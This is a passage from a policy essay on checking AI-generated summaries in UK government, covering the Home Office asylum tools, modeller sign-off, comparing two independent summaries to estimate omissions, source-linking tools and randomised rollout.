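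Departments can also fall behind on rules they have accepted. According to the Open Rights Group, the Home Office confirmed that it did not follow the principles in the government's AI Playbook for its asylum tools, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. But the Playbook appeared in February 2025, before the full rollout of either tool. The Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) shows that the science department had postponed most of its deadlines for improving oversight of AI in government from early 2026 to the autumn or later. A shortage of staff and money was one of the main reasons.

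Publishing the advice itself would allow a much better check. Hallett's COVID-19 inquiry recommended that, in a future emergency, the UK's governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social technical advice as early as they can, with exceptions for reasons such as national security. The practice in 2020 did not cover economic advice. If it had, publication would have exposed the missing comparison for the circuit-breaker lockdown while the lockdown was still under debate.

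For an AI summary, the department would also need to publish the table behind it and the instructions given to the language model.

Officials who expect to see their words in a newspaper may write more guardedly or give their real advice in conversation, and this effect of publication is harder to measure than the staff time it takes. Delaying publication by some weeks would reduce the pressure on officials, but outsiders would then find a mistake only after the minister had acted on it. Publishing the table and the list of assumptions at once, and the advice later, might be a reasonable compromise, because the numbers don't show what any official recommended.

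### Sign-off by modellers

Modellers are well placed to notice when a summary drops an assumption. IPCC authors can veto unsupported changes, but this did not stop governments from deleting figures in 2014. A modeller who signs off a minister's brief would therefore need the power to add sentences as well as reject them.

Modellers also overlook things, even in their own work. The abstract of the American vaccination projections, for example, left out conditions. An epidemic modeller may not object to a missing cost column, since costs are outside their field. It would help to give the modeller a short list of questions, such as which scenario each number comes from and which option looks better because of something the summary omits.

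The delay could be short, because one modeller could read a single page in less than an hour and, unlike SAGE, would not have to reconcile several teams' work. The modeller would have to approve the final text, because if a private office then asked a language model to cut the page in half, the minister would read a version the modeller had not approved.

### A second summary

Two people or systems could also summarize the same source independently, and an official could compare the results. Any fact that appears in only one summary is worth checking. The official could also use the overlap to estimate roughly how much both summaries missed, using a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations.

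Suppose one summary has 12 important facts and the other has 10, and six appear in both. The first summary includes six of the second's 10 facts, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all the important facts, there are 20 in total, since 12 is 60% of 20. Together, the two summaries contain 16 different facts, so about four are probably missing from both.

This works only if the summarizers leave out different facts. If two language models both tend to leave out the annex where the modellers list their assumptions, their summaries will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. With nine shared facts instead of six, the same calculation gives a total of about 13, which is how many different facts the summaries already contain, so the official would conclude that nothing was missing. Pairing a language model with a person is likely to reveal more omissions than pairing two language models,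 although it costs more.

A second AI summary costs almost nothing to generate, but someone has to spend time comparing the texts. An office without time to do this for every decision could do it only for those that would be hard to reverse. No published trial seems to have tested whether the comparison helps officials make better decisions.

### Links from sentences to numbers

Links to the source make it quicker to check a summary. Users of the Home Office's country information tool said it provided enough information and references for 82% of their queries. The tool's task was different from summarizing interviews, so the figure can't show how much the references contributed.

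For years, the IPCC's Summaries for Policymakers have linked statements to the relevant sections of the full report, but Galiani and colleagues still found that the summaries leaned towards the severe end of the ranges. A reader who follows a reference can confirm that a figure is in the source and will see the lower end of the range beside it, but few readers look. EpiNarrate records its calculations, but a summary still stated a comparison backwards. Readers who follow a link have to check what the number means as well as whether it matches the source.

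Ordinary links also start from the summary, so they can't lead a reader to something it leaves out. A tool could instead open the table of results and highlight every cell the summary used. For a brief based on the 78% figure, it would highlight only two upper bounds in the table of three epidemic responses, and nothing in the cost column. An ensemble with millions of entries has too many cells to show individually, so the tool would have to show which scenarios, outcomes and regions the summary used. Developers could add this with little extra work to a system like EpiNarrate, which already records the source of each number.

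### What outsiders cannot learn from a system in use

The Open Rights Group found that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%, as the Electronic Immigration Network reports. These figures cast doubt on the claim that the AI tools have made the system faster overall. They don't show that the tools slowed it down, because there may have been fewer cases to decide. The number of people waiting for a first decision had halved in the year to June, according to Bot Mutiny's account of WIRED's reporting.

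The Home Office gave the interview summarizer to all caseworkers in the same month, so no group without it remains for comparison. Introducing it office by office in random order would have taken little extra effort and made its effect on speed and decisions much clearer. A government that gives ministers' offices an AI summarizer could also introduce it in random order.

The Home Office has not published the prompts, and it refused five of the Open Rights Group's ten freedom of information requests because answering them would cost too much. Illingworth instead tried to reconstruct the prompt and ran the reconstruction a hundred times. Such a test can show how much the output of a similar tool varies, but the real prompt may contain an instruction that changes the results, as one extra line did in the audit by Peters and Chin-Yee.

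Outsiders can't tell what an AI summary omitted unless they have both the summary and its source. If a department published both, along with the prompt, researchers could measure omissions and slant. They still wouldn't know whether the summary had changed a decision, because the minister might have already decided or heard the missing figure from a colleague. To find out, the department would have to vary the summaries at random or record the minister's intended decision before they read one.

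An inspector with access to confidential files could do some of this work without publishing anything. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked the Open Rights Group for more information about the asylum tools while choosing next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny, but has not announced an inspection of them. An inspection would be especially useful because interview transcripts contain people's accounts of persecution, which the Home Office cannot publish. Epidemic and economic models seldom produce anything so private, so a government could let outsiders check most of its model summaries without exposing anyone.
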